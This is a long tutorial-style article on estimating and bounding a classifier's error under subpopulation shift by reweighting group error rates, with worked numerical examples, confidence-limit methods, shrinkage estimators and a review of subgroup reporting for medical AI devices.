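# Bounding classifier error under subpopulation shift from group-wise error rates

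## What subpopulation shift is and how group error rates determine target error

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labeling a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Before a hospital relies on a classifier, someone tests it on cases with known answers and measures its error rate, the fraction of cases it gets wrong. This rate depends on both the classifier and the cases in the test. If the classifier does badly on images from portable scanners and the test includes few of them, the measured error rate will be lower than the error rate on a ward that mainly uses portable scanners.

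In subpopulation shift, only the mix of cases changes between testing and deployment. The same kinds of case appear, and each kind looks the same as before, but some become more common and others rarer. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare risk model built on data from academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of the patients. The model then serves a region where the same group makes up 30%.

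The mix of groups matters more when their error rates differ more. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, reports that a land-use classifier for satellite images was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. That classifier would lose 2.25 percentage points of accuracy for every ten percentage points of its images that shifted from the Americas to Africa, even if the kinds of images from each region stayed the same.

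Because the groups themselves stay the same, we can calculate the classifier's new overall error rate without labelling new cases. It is the average of the error rates in each group, weighted by the groups' new proportions. Most of the difficulty is in knowing whether those error rates and proportions are accurate.

### Source, target and groups

The *source data* are the labelled cases used to count the classifier's errors before the shift. They must not include its training data, since a classifier usually does better on examples it was trained on. The *target data* are the cases the classifier is applied to in deployment, where the inputs are available but the true labels are not.

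Each case belongs to exactly one *group*, such as an age band, a hospital or a device type. The *group error rate* R_g is the share of cases in group g that the classifier gets wrong. The *group proportions* p_g and q_g are group g's shares of the source and target cases, respectively, and each set adds up to 1.

Under *subpopulation shift*, the group proportions change, but the distribution of inputs and labels within each group (how often each combination of an input and a correct label occurs) stays the same. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same idea by treating source and target as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. It lets groups depend on an attribute, the label or both. Groups that depend on the label cannot be counted directly in unlabelled data. If the labels themselves are the groups, the result is *label shift*, which Asiaee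 and Aryan treat separately. In label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given label does not.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) uses "subpopulation shift" in a nearly opposite sense, to mean a change in the data distribution within a particular subgroup. Under this within-group shift, the weighted average can be wrong.

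Subpopulation shift can change the overall probability of a label given an input. Suppose two hospitals send images that look alike, but one treats sicker patients. The probability of disease given the image then depends on which hospital sent it. If the hospital with sicker patients sends a larger share of the images, that probability rises across the whole caseload. This is still subpopulation shift because nothing within either hospital has changed.

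### An invented example with three device types

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier handles cases from three types of device, A, B and C. The source data contain 4,000 labelled cases, and a later sample from deployment contains 2,000 unlabelled ones.

| Device type | Source cases | Errors | R_g | p_g | Deployment cases | q_g | q_g × R_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 96 | 4% | 60% | 800 | 40% | 1.6% |
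| B | 1,200 | 96 | 8% | 30% | 500 | 25% | 2.0% |
| C | 400 | 80 | 20% | 10% | 700 | 35% | 7.0% |
| All | 4,000 | 272 | 6.8% | 100% | 2,000 | 100% | 10.6% |

The source error is 272 mistakes in 4,000 cases, or 6.8%. Multiplying each group's error rate by its share of the deployment cases and adding the results gives the *reweighted error*, 10.6%. This corresponds to 212 mistakes in the 2,000 deployment cases. Type C accounts for 140 of them, though it accounted for fewer than a third of the source mistakes. The calculation does not assume that the classifier has become worse on any device.

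Weighting individual source cases gives the same figure. Each case gets the weight q_g/p_g, its group's target share divided by its source share, which is about 0.67 for type A, 0.83 for type B and 3.5 for type C. The 272 errors then count as 424 weighted errors out of 4,000, again 10.6%. This method is called *importance weighting*. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) explains that the weight can depend on the group alone because only the group proportions have changed.

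That paper, like much of the literature, uses weights to train a classifier. Asiaee and Aryan show that when training data is limited, weights partway back towards the training mix do better than the full weights. Their result concerns which classifier to fit, whereas here the classifier is fixed and the weights only affect how one averages its mistakes.

### Why the weighted average gives the target error

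Pick a target case at random. It belongs to group g with probability q_g, and if it does, the classifier gets it wrong with probability R_g,target, the group's error rate in deployment. Since every case belongs to exactly one group, adding over the groups gives the overall target error R_T:

R_T = Σ q_g R_g,target

This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any classifier, partition or kind of shift. It can't be used as it stands, because computing R_g,target requires the missing target labels.

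The assumption comes in at the next step. Whether a fixed classifier errs on a case depends only on the input and the true label. If the distribution of inputs and labels inside group g is the same in source and target, the share of cases on which the classifier errs must be the same too, so R_g,target equals R_g,source. Substituting gives the identity that everything else rests on:

R_T = Σ q_g R_g,source

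Asiaee and Aryan write it for two groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) use it for any number of groups, and they too hold the model fixed.

Subpopulation shift requires the distribution of inputs and labels within each group to stay the same, but the derivation needs only unchanged group error rates. Images from type A could become brighter, or the patients older, and the identity would still hold as long as the classifier's error rate on type A stayed at 4%.

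The stronger assumption, that the distribution within each group is stable, is still useful. It makes the identity hold for every fixed classifier, including a later replacement, and for any other measure that averages a score over cases. Knowing that one classifier has equal group error rates in source and target does not guarantee this. Stability also gives a reason to expect equal error rates, for example when each group keeps the same devices, kind of patient and labelling rules. Without it, equal rates would be a coincidence, and confirming them would require target labels.

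### The overlap condition

Computing the sum requires an error rate for every group that occurs in the target. The source data provide no error rate for a group that is absent from the source, and reweighting the other groups cannot supply one. The *overlap condition* therefore requires p_g > 0 wherever q_g > 0.

*WILDS*, by Koh and colleagues, makes much the same distinction. It uses "subpopulation shift" when every test domain also occurs in training, and "domain generalization" when the test domains are new, as when a tumour classifier trained on tissue slides from some hospitals has to work at another. Yang and colleagues define subpopulation shift more broadly. One of their four basic types, "attribute generalization", covers attributes with no training data at all. Estimating a group's error rate requires labelled source data from that group, whether or not the group appeared in training.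 If a hospital contributed nothing to training but supplied a few hundred labelled test cases, those cases can be used to estimate its error rate.

Suppose a share u of the deployment cases comes from a device type D that nobody has tested. The term u × R_D in the sum is then unknown. Since R_D can be anything from 0 to 1, the target error lies between the sum over the tested groups and that sum plus u. If D supplies 5% of the cases, this interval is 5 percentage points wide, which may be tolerable. If D supplies 30%, the interval is 30 points wide and close to useless.

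The gap is easy to overlook. A weighted average over source cases contains no case from D, but it still produces a number, with no sign that anything is missing. Rescaling the proportions of the tested groups to add up to 1 does not help, because it assumes that D's error rate equals the weighted average of the others. A group that occurs in the source but no longer in deployment only wastes labels, since its weight is zero.

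Overlap is also a reason to work with groups instead of raw inputs. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features, one of which doesn't affect the classifier's performance. That feature takes values between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. Weighting on both features gives every source data point a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the true performance, but weighting on the relevant feature alone gives the correct estimate.

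Their method, Mandoline, builds on this. Users write simple rules that sort cases into "slices", and the method reweights using those slices. Unlike groups, slices may overlap and contain mistakes. Mandoline also assumes that the probability of a label given an input stays fixed. In tests on language and image tasks, its estimates had up to three times less error than standard importance weighting when the slices fully captured the shift, and up to two times less when they did not. On a sentiment-analysis task, it closely estimated drops in accuracy as large as 23 points. These are best cases, but they show that reweighting by coarse categories can track a large real drop in accuracy.

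### Composition and within-group change

If labels from deployment do arrive later, the observed error may not match the reweighted error. Writing R_S for the source error, and adding and subtracting the reweighted error in the difference R_T − R_S, splits the change into two parts:

R_T − R_S = Σ (q_g − p_g) R_g,source + Σ q_g (R_g,target − R_g,source)

The sum containing (q_g − p_g) is the *composition term*, the effect of the new mix at the old error rates. The sum containing the difference in error rates is the *within-group term*. In the example, the composition term is −0.8 points from type A, −0.4 from type B and +5.0 from type C. These add up to 3.8 points, the entire increase from 6.8% to 10.6%. If all three devices had the same error rate, the composition term would be zero for any new mix, because the changes in share sum to zero.

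Computing the within-group term requires target labels, but computing the composition term does not. Assuming subpopulation shift means assuming that the within-group term is zero. This term weights each group's change in error rate by the group's target proportion, so an extra percentage point of error on type C adds 0.35 points to the overall error, compared with 0.10 points under the source mix. The within-group term also includes the effect of changes in a *hidden subgroup*, a set of cases with its own error rate that no recorded variable identifies.

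The within-group term can be zero even when group error rates have changed, because an improvement in one group can cancel a deterioration in another. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) similarly criticizes existing tools because most of them explain changes in average performance, and it proposes a framework for finding shifts that disproportionately harm one subgroup.

### Older versions of the same calculation

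Demographers and epidemiologists have used this calculation since the nineteenth century and call it *direct standardisation*. It applies the death rate of each age group in one population to the age structure of another. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces its history from a dispute at the Statistical Society of London. Chadwick had compared districts by their average age at death. At the next meeting, in January 1844, the actuary Neison objected that no two districts have the same distribution of ages, and calculated what each district's average age at death would have been with the age structure of the metropolis. From 1883 the Registrar-General's reports routinely used direct standardisation, with the 1881 census of England and Wales as the standard. The reweighted error is the same calculation with mistakes in place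 of deaths, device types in place of age groups, and the deployment sample in place of the census.

Early users also met the method's main weakness, which is that the result depends on how the population is partitioned. Keiding and Clayton reproduce a table from the Danish statistician Westergaard, who in 1882 compared 341 deaths among Danish doctors with the number expected from general mortality. Age-specific rates for the whole country gave 301 expected deaths, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number for the same doctors was 392, which made them look rather healthy.

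Survey statisticians use the same average to correct for unrepresentative samples, a method called *post-stratification*. Gelman and Carlin (2000), in *Poststratification and weighting adjustments*, write the population mean as the average of the cell means, weighted by cell size, and call this the "basic poststratification identity". If a sample has 90 men and 110 women but the population has equal numbers of each, the estimate is half the men's mean plus half the women's. The method assumes that everyone within a cell was equally likely to be sampled. The corresponding problem for a classifier is that a group's labelled cases may be easier than its other cases, for example because someone sent only clear images for labelling.

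An earlier version of the split into composition and within-group change appears in a 1955 paper by the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, she divided the difference between two crude death rates into a part due to age-specific rates and a part due to age structure. She treated the two populations symmetrically, so in the notation for classifiers, her version weights each group's difference in error rate by the average of p_g and q_g, and each group's difference in proportion by the average of its two error rates.

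Kitagawa's symmetric decomposition suits a comparison in which both sets of rates are known. A forecast of deployment error has no target rates, so its composition term has to use source rates alone. If this one-sided version is applied after the fact and a group's share and error rate have both risen, the within-group term includes the whole joint effect, whereas Kitagawa's version splits it equally between the two terms. Miettinen proposed a ratio version in 1972. In the example, its factor for the effect of composition is 10.6/6.8, or about 1.56.

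Economists know a relative of Kitagawa's method as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, named after two 1973 papers. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects that decomposition to the study of classifiers. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes a fall in performance, without using groups, partly to a change in the inputs and partly to a change in how labels depend on inputs.

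The distinction between a change in inputs and a change in how labels depend on inputs does not match the distinction between a change in composition and a change within groups. If the images from type C become blurrier, the inputs change, but the change is within a group. In the two-hospital example, a change in composition alone alters how labels depend on inputs across the whole caseload.

### An estimate is not an upper bound

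The 10.6% figure is an estimate of the target error, and it can be too low as easily as too high. It treats the observed error rates and proportions as exact. The 20% error rate for type C comes from 80 mistakes in 400 cases, and another 400 cases would probably have given a somewhat different count. The 35% share also comes from a sample. The within-group term may also be nonzero. Someone who must guarantee that the error will stay under a limit needs an *upper bound*, a number that the target error cannot exceed as long as certain stated conditions hold.

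A proposition by Kim and colleagues shows how the two differ. It uses the *total variation distance* between the source and target proportions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. (For distributions in general, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.) In the example, the distance is half of 20 + 5 + 25 points, or 25%. This is the smallest share of the caseload that must change groups to turn the source mix into the target mix.

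The change in error equals this distance, times the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates, times an alignment factor between −1 and 1. The alignment factor depends on which groups gained share and which lost it. Type C, with an error rate of 20%, gained all 25 percentage points of share. Types A and B lost them in a ratio of four to one, which gives an average error rate of 4.8% for the lost share. The difference between these error rates is 15.2 points, and the full gap between C and A is 16 points, so the factor is 15.2/16 = 0.95. Multiplying 25% by 16 points and by 0.95 gives the 3.8 points of the composition term.

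Setting the alignment factor to 1 turns this equality into an upper bound. The error can rise by at most 4.0 points, to 10.8%, and a shift that moved all 25 points from A to C would reach that bound. If the new proportions are known, the bound adds nothing to the estimate. It is useful when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. If the size is also unknown, the only remaining bound is the *worst-group error*, the largest group error rate, which is 20% here.

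Both bounds treat the group error rates from the source as exact. If the deployment proportions match the counts but the classifier's true error rate on type C is 21% instead of 20%, the target error is 10.95%, which exceeds the bound of 10.8%.

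## Choosing groups and measuring the error rate in each

The reweighted error of 10.6% depends on the choice to group cases by device type and on how precisely the labelled cases measure each group's error rate.

### How finely to divide the cases

Suppose the records had distinguished only type A from "other devices". The classifier made 176 mistakes on the 1,600 source cases from other devices, or 11%. Those devices supply 60% of the deployment cases, so the reweighted error would be 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 11% = 8.2%, well below 10.6%. The ratio of type B to type C cases shifts from 3:1 in the source to 5:7 in deployment, which raises the error rate among "other devices" from 11% to 15% although nothing has changed within B or C.

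Merging two groups does no harm if they have the same error rate or if their relative sizes stay the same. Otherwise, the merged group's error rate changes as the proportions of the two groups change, which is why unchanged error rates are more plausible with finer groups. Likewise, splitting each device type by age matters only if the error rate varies with age on that device and the ages of its patients have shifted.

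The number of labeled cases limits how finely one can divide them into groups. Crossing three device types with five age bands and eight hospitals gives 3 × 5 × 8 = 120 cells. The 4,000 source cases then average 33 per cell, and the 400 from type C average 10. If the true error rate in a cell is 20%, a sample of ten cases will contain no errors about 11% of the time. Real cells are also uneven. If one hospital supplies 2% of the type C cases and one age band makes up 5% of them, independently of hospital, the expected number in their shared cell is 0.4, and the cell will be empty about two times in three. If any case from an empty cell appears in deployment, the overlap condition is violated.

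*meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for measuring performance by group, points out that crossing attributes produces combinatorially many groups, some of them very small. This can happen even in a large dataset. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, studied predictions of death in hospital with records from 212,140 patients. Of these patients, 8,189 were Black and 24,638 were aged 18 to 29. In that age group, 0.69% died. If age, sex and ethnicity were independent, the records would include about 410 Black men under 30, and about three of them would have died, which is too few to estimate how often a model misses a death in this group.

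Groups defined by device type can also have too few positive cases for a precise estimate. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, published in March 2026, compared a human reader with an AI system on mammograms from 45,602 women. Of its 29 subgroups, 25 had fewer than 300 positive cases. One manufacturer's X-ray systems had only 35, and on those the AI arm's sensitivity (the share of cancers it caught) was 5.7 percentage points lower than the human arm's. The 95% interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference, so the data can't show whether there is a serious problem with that equipment or none.

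Whoever chooses the groups should do so before looking at the error counts. If someone tries twenty groupings and keeps the one with the lowest upper limit, that limit no longer holds with 95% confidence, because the search favours groupings that gave low limits by chance.

It also helps to ask why error rates differ between groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose inputs or labels have different distributions. Type C's 20% error rate might therefore come from the patients rather than the device. If clinicians use type C mainly for the sickest patients, and sick patients are harder to classify, then the error rate depends on severity, and device type is a proxy for it. The proxy fails when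 clinicians start using type C for healthier patients. Grouping by severity as well as device type would fix this, if severity is recorded.

### Groups that include the true label

Device type, hospital and age are inputs or context, so the cases in groups defined by them can be counted in deployment. A group can also include the true label, as in "type C with disease" and "type C without disease". The error rate is the share of diseased cases that the classifier misses in the first group, and the share of healthy cases that it wrongly flags in the second.

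Grouping by device and label can keep each group's error rate stable when grouping by device alone does not. Suppose that on some device the classifier misses 30% of diseased cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If one patient in ten has the disease, its error rate on that device is 12%. If three in ten have it, the error rate rises to 16%, even though the error rates on diseased and healthy patients are unchanged. The identity then no longer holds for groups defined by device alone, because the group's error rate has changed. When the groups are also split by label, only their proportions change, and the reweighting can handle that.

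The drawbacks are that the target proportions of these groups have to be estimated indirectly and that the number of labeled cases in each group can quickly become small. For example, a device with 400 source cases and a disease rate of one in ten has only 40 diseased cases from which to measure the miss rate.

Which grouping is better depends on what stays fixed. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues use causal diagrams to work this out for differences between groups. If the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in every group, a model performs equally well across groups on cases with the same inputs. If diseased cases look the same in every group, healthy cases do too, and the model does not use group membership, it performs equally well across groups on cases with the same label. If the disease looks different from one group to another, which they call "presentation shift", neither comparison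 is enough to remove the differences. The same reasoning applies between source and target. Grouping by label helps when the disease becomes more or less common, but not when its appearance on the image changes.

### An upper limit for one group

If the labelled cases in a group are independent draws from that group, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution. The observed error rate then has a standard error of √(R_g(1 − R_g)/n_g), where n_g is the number of labelled source cases in the group. For type C this is √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or 2 percentage points. A one-sided 95% upper limit is calculated so that it is no lower than the true rate in at least 95% of samples.

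The quickest method treats the observed rate as normally distributed and adds 1.645 standard errors to it, which gives 23.3% for type C. The normal distribution is an approximation, and so is the standard error, because it is calculated from the observed rate instead of the true one.

The *Clopper–Pearson*, or exact binomial, limit avoids both. For type C, it is the true error rate at which the probability of 80 or fewer mistakes in 400 cases is exactly 5%, which is 23.6%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage at any sample size, and usually gives a little more because the number of mistakes must be a whole number.

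Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed limit. The probability that the observed rate falls short of the true rate by t or more is at most exp(−2n_g t²). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a margin of √(ln 20/(2n_g)). For 400 cases, the margin is 6.1 points and the limit is 26.1%. The margin doesn't depend on the error rate, so it has to be wide enough for a true rate of 50%, where the count varies most. This makes it wider than necessary for a classifier that is usually right. However, the inequality applies to any score between 0 and 1, not just to right and wrong answers.

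The normal and exact limits are close for large groups but differ greatly for a group with 20 cases and no mistakes. The normal limit for that group is 0%, because the estimated standard error is zero. The exact limit is 13.9%, and Hoeffding's is 27.4%. Wilson's score interval, a better approximation than the simple normal one, gives a limit of 11.9%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of each subgroup.

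"Exact" refers only to the binomial calculation. If the 400 type C cases were four near-identical images from each of 100 patients, they would carry about as much information as 100 independent cases, and the standard error would be 4 points instead of 2. These formulas account for this only if one counts patients instead of images.

### From group limits to a limit on target error

Here the target proportions of 40%, 25% and 35% are assumed known, so only the error rates are uncertain. One can either find an upper limit for each group's error rate and take the weighted average of the limits, or find an upper limit for the weighted average error rate directly.

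Averaging the limits requires all of them to hold at once. The probability that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities (the *union bound*). With three groups, giving each limit a failure probability of 5%/3, or about 1.67%, ensures that all three hold together with probability at least 95%. When they do, their average weighted by q_g is at least the target error. This stricter requirement raises the multiplier for normal limits from 1.645 to 2.128 standard errors and replaces ln 20 with ln 60 in Hoeffding limits.

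The direct method uses the fact that the samples from different groups are independent, so the variances of their contributions add up. The variance of the reweighted error is

Σ q_g² R_g(1 − R_g)/n_g

Type A contributes 0.0000026 to the variance, type B 0.0000038 and type C 0.0000490. The total is 0.0000554, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.74 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to 10.6% gives about 11.8%.

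| Method | Limit for A | Limit for B | Limit for C | Upper limit on target error | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, normal | – | – | – | 11.82% | approximate |
| Union of normal limits | 4.85% | 9.67% | 24.26% | 12.85% | approximate |
| Union of exact binomial limits | 4.94% | 9.83% | 24.63% | 13.05% | guaranteed |
| Direct, Hoeffding | – | – | – | 13.12% | guaranteed |
| Union of Hoeffding limits | 6.92% | 12.13% | 27.15% | 15.30% | guaranteed |

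The guarantees assume independent cases, known proportions and unchanged group error rates.

From the same data, the direct normal method gives about 11.8% and the other normal method gives about 12.9%. Half of the gap comes from the second method's stricter multiplier. The other half comes from adding the groups' standard errors, which treats all three observed rates as if they were too low together. That rarely happens with independent samples, and the direct method accounts for this by adding variances instead.

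Replacing the normal limits with exact ones loosens the bound by only 0.2 points here, because each group has at least 80 mistakes. Using the union of Hoeffding limits loosens it far more. For type A, which has an error rate of 4%, the Hoeffding margin is 2.9 points, compared with 0.9 for the normal margin.

Hoeffding's inequality also applies directly to a weighted sum of independent cases. The margin is √(½ ln 20 × Σ q_g²/n_g), or 2.5 points, which gives a guaranteed limit of 13.12%. This limit is about as low as the exact binomial one and needs no correction for the number of groups.

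Splitting groups into smaller cells makes the difference between the direct and union methods much larger. Suppose the cases from each device type are spread evenly over the 40 combinations of age band and hospital, in both source and deployment. The union of Hoeffding limits over all 120 cells rises from 15.3% to 51.6%, which is too loose to be useful. The direct Hoeffding limit stays at 13.12%, because splitting a group leaves the sum of q_g²/n_g unchanged when the weights q_g/p_g within the group are equal. Unequal weights raise the sum. Small cells therefore do not harm the limit on overall error unless one of them becomes common in deployment. For example, if a single type C cell with 10 labelled cases grew to 10% of the deployment cases, it would add a variance of 0.00016, nearly three times the whole variance in the original example.

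The advantage of union limits is that, once all the group limits hold, they hold for every possible set of target proportions, and so for the worst-group error too, whose estimate is biased. The direct limits apply only to one set of proportions, fixed in advance. Someone who expects the mix to keep changing may reasonably prefer the union of exact limits, at 13.05%, to a lower limit that covers only this month's mix.

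The direct normal limit can also fail badly when a small group has a large weight. Suppose type C had only 20 labelled cases, all classified correctly. The upper limit on the target error would be 4.0%, because type C would add nothing to the estimate or the variance. But a classifier with a true error rate of 13.9% on type C would still get all 20 cases right one time in twenty, and that error rate alone would add 4.9 percentage points to the target error.

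We can also use the variance formula to see where more labels would help. Type C accounts for 88% of the variance. Labelling another 400 type C cases would lower the direct limit from 11.8% to 11.5% if their error rate were the same, while labelling 400 more type A cases would leave it at 11.8%.

### Borrowing strength across small groups

A cell with ten cases from elderly patients on type C devices resembles other type C cells and other cells with elderly patients, so their results can help estimate its error rate. Statisticians call this "borrowing strength".

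The naive estimator uses each group's own error rate, which is correct on average but noisy in small groups. The pooled estimator gives every group the overall error rate, which is much less noisy but wrong wherever groups differ. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that uses the data to find a compromise between the two.

SureMap treats each observed group error rate as the true rate plus normal noise with variance σ²/n_g, where n_g is the number of cases in the group and σ² is the same for every group. For groups defined by sex and age, it models each true rate as the sum of a part common to all groups, a part for the group's sex, a part for its age band and a remainder specific to the group. It assumes that each part comes from a normal distribution and calculates the most probable true rates given the observed ones. The fewer cases a group has, the more its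 estimate moves from its observed rate towards the rate predicted from its sex and age band.

How far it moves depends on how large each kind of part usually is. SureMap sets these sizes with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates a method's expected squared error from the observed rates alone. No data has to be set aside for tuning, which matters when data is scarce. A second version of SureMap also uses results from other organisations that run the same model. They only need to share group averages and counts, so a hospital could take part without releasing patient records.

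Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with the error rates in the full data. SureMap was clearly more accurate than all the competing methods on hospital records of diabetes patients and on census records, with groups defined by race, sex and age. Its advantage was largest in small groups. On speech recognition, it did about as well as an older shrinkage method.

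Sharing results between organisations helped more. One test applied a model trained on Californian census data to 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, SureMap halved the average error of the naive estimates in a typical state, and it made the estimates worse in only two of the 50. In a test with 20 sets of speech recordings, it reduced the average error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every set. Data from one additional organisation was enough to beat the best method that used a single organisation's data. These comparisons left out groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data, so they do not show how well the method works for the rarest groups.

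A shrunken estimate has lower average error, but it can still fall below a cell's true error rate, so it is not an upper limit. Suppose we shrink the result from a type C cell with ten labelled cases towards the 20% rate of type C as a whole. If σ² is 0.061, as it would be in the running example, and we expect cells to differ from 20% by about 5 points, the cell's own result gets a weight of 29%. If the cell's true error rate is 40%, the estimate will average about 26%. The method understates error rates most in cells where they are unusually high. Khodak and colleagues warn that the estimates lean towards "less disparity", and call it extremely important to accompany them with confidence intervals.

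Shrinkage can lower the estimate for the whole caseload too. The pooled estimator would give all three device types an error rate of 6.8%, so the composition term would disappear. Shrinking each device type's rate a fifth of the way towards 6.8% would remove a fifth of that term and lower the reweighted error from 10.6% to 9.8%. With at least 400 cases per device, a well-tuned method would shrink the rates much less than that. The risk of underestimating the error is greater when cells are small and the mix shifts towards those with high error rates.

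A shrinkage model can produce an upper limit from the range of true rates that are plausible under it. This limit depends on an assumption about how much groups differ, which the exact binomial limit does not need. Medical statisticians accept a similar dependence when they use shrinkage to compare treatment effects across subgroups of a clinical trial. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance has proposed shrinkage for this purpose, and cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that shrinkage can predict effects better than standard estimates.

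Another approach is to add synthetic test cases for small groups. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) trains a generative model on the labelled test data, uses it to create cases for a small group, and measures the classifier's performance on them. In the paper's experiments, this gave more accurate estimates for minority groups than the real test data alone. Because the synthetic cases contain no new observations, the gain comes from patterns the generative model learns from the other groups, and the method depends on those patterns holding in the small group. The paper also repeats the process with several generative models to obtain an interval, but the interval measures how much the models disagree, so it doesn't account for any mistake they all share.

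### Whether developers publish group-wise results

If a hospital buys a classifier and combines the developer's group error rates with its own group proportions, it also needs the number of cases behind each rate to calculate an upper limit. An error rate of 20% has an exact upper limit of 23.6% if it comes from 400 cases, but about 40% if it comes from 20.

An overall figure gives little information about any one group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate the lowest group performance compatible with an overall result. If a product catches 84% of cases overall and women make up 47% of the patients, it could catch only 66% of cases among women. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the lower limit is zero. In the running example, type C supplies a tenth of the source cases, so an overall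 source error of 6.8% would by itself allow an error rate of up to 68% on type C.

The same review covers 545 published validation studies of commercial radiology products, collected in November 2024. Only 77 (14%) reported both performance by sex, age or ethnicity and the number of patients in those groups. Of the 67 that reported performance by age, 27 did not report how many patients were in each age group. Walston and colleagues found no evidence that reporting was better in newer studies or that manufacturer sponsorship made a difference.

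Many of the studies were also too small to give reliable results for each group. For products that detect tuberculosis, the review estimates that measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes at least 139 patients of each sex with the disease. If one patient in ten has tuberculosis, a study needs 1,399 patients of each sex. One study with that disease rate had 1,232 patients in total. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets, 14 may have been too small.

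*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 public summaries of authorised devices released by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2021 to 2025, and analysed the 519 that mentioned relevant topics. Evidence on fairness, typically performance by subgroup, appeared in 130 summaries, which is 25% of those analysed and 12% of those screened. Among the analysed summaries, the share with such evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, so practice is improving, though a summary could be counted as having it without giving any case counts.

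An earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), examined 903 devices on the FDA's list, of which 505 had a clinical performance study. Information on sex subgroups was available for 145 of these and on age subgroups for 117. These figures look slightly better than the later count's, but some of the information may only describe who took part, not how well the device worked for them.

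Even the total number of cases is often missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in September 2025, found a sample size for 323 of 691 devices. The median sample size was 300, fewer than the type C cases alone in the running example.

Results by type of equipment, which the example needs, are also rare. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, published in January 2026, examined the package inserts of products approved in Japan. The inserts for three products (15%) reported performance by scanner manufacturer, and none reported it by age, sex or ethnicity. One system detected 65% of lung nodules on one manufacturer's scanners and 69% on another's, with between 1.3 and 2.0 false alarms per patient depending on the manufacturer.

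Regulators have begun to address the subject. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what developers should submit and how they should manage a device after release. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidance addresses bias, data quality and performance validation. The draft describes its recommendations as nonbinding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made a final version one of its top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

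In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. According to Walston and colleagues, the mark indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. They also say that neither American nor European rules require developers to publish the evidence they submit in a peer-reviewed journal. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further for high-risk systems by requiring the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. That would cover age bands more clearly than device types, and an error rate alone doesn't give the number of cases or mistakes. A hospital that wants to calculate a limit will often have to ask the manufacturer for those numbers for each group, or label a sample of its own.

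## Estimating group proportions in the deployment data

The reweighted error also depends on the group proportions in deployment. If every case comes with a reliable record of its device type, we can estimate these proportions by counting the cases in each group. Estimation is harder when the records contain mistakes, when someone has to guess a case's group, or when the groups depend on the missing labels.

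### Counting recorded groups

Suppose the 2,000 cases are a random sample from a much larger caseload. Type C's share of 35% then has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65/2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. The effect on the reweighted error is much smaller. A sample with too many type C cases has too few from the other devices, so a mistake in the shares only matters to the extent that the devices' error rates differ. For m unlabelled cases, the multinomial distribution gives the reweighted error an extra variance of

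Var_q(R_g)/m = [Σ q_g R_g² − (Σ q_g R_g)²]/m

Here Var_q(R_g) is the variance of the group error rates, weighted by q_g. In the example it is 0.01624 − 0.01124 = 0.0050. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.74 from the labelled data. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, and the combined standard error is 0.76 points. The direct normal limit on target error rises only from 11.82% to 11.85%.

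Counting error would be as large as the error from the labelled data only if there were about 90 deployment cases or fewer. With m unlabelled cases, the standard error from counting is at most half the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by √m. If the gap is 16 points, 256 cases are enough to keep it at or below half a point, whatever the group proportions are. Labelling more type C cases therefore usually helps more than counting more devices.

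A hospital that logs every case knows the proportions for that period exactly, and sampling error matters only when it projects them forward.

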